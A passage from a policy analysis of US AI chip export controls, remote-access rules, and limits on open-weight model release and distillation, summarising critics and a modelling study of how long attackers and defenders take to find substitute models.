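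The Bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier data centre deals contestable, and expects industry to comment on the size of the limit.

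Broader criticism concerns what chip controls don't cover. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) argues that chip controls can't keep pace with software that people can copy cheaply and adapt easily, and calls for AI systems that detect and contain attacks. The International Center for Law & Economics would likewise put more effort into hardening and monitoring the systems people already use. *Small models, big threats* (2026) adds that the US doesn't restrict the chips in MacBooks, which can run many advanced models. The November rule tightened chip controls but formally removed an export control on certain model weights, announced in January 2025 but never enforced.

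These objections are convincing if the aim is to keep an existing ability away from individuals. Toner calls export controls useless for preventing someone from stacking eight graphics cards in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many developers can build a world-class cluster. The controls may still affect individuals indirectly. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so a policy that delays those companies also delays when anyone can download a stronger model, at least until another developer, such as Amazon, releases one as good.

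### Limits on access and open release

Leading developers can restrict who uses a model, and governments can restrict which models companies release. If a follower can't download the weights, it has to pay for its own exploration and final training run. If it also can't query the model, it can't use the outputs for distillation. These restrictions don't stop followers from using published methods, hiring departing staff, benefiting from falling training costs or learning that the capability is possible.

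A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer or withdraw the model, but it can't recall weights that people have already copied. A government that wants to limit the open release of weights therefore has to act before the release, when it may know least about what the model can do.

Commey argues that withholding a model delays only the people who have no other way to get a similar one. A state agency might steal the weights, distil the model or use a foreign equivalent, while a volunteer who maintains widely used software might have none of these options. In the baseline case, sophisticated attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute and scattered defenders take 1.43 years. After a year of restriction, 61% of those attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50% of the defenders. An open release would give the capability to the remaining 39%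 of the attackers and 50% of the defenders.

But release would also give it to opportunistic attackers, who seldom have any substitute and so gain the most. Commey therefore doesn't conclude that release is better. Each policy in the model, from controlled access to minimally restricted open weights, is best under some assumptions, and nobody has good measurements of the rates that determine which policy is best.

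Limits on distillation face a similar difficulty. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that an outright ban would be unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He would punish large-scale fraud instead. He expects that ending it would slow Chinese developers but not stop them, since they also do serious research themselves.

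Lawfare accepts that governments will probably need to review some models before release, but criticises the American process because its standards are unknown and its legal authority is contested. It adds that some of the most serious future risks may come from models that companies use internally, which a review tied to release doesn't cover.
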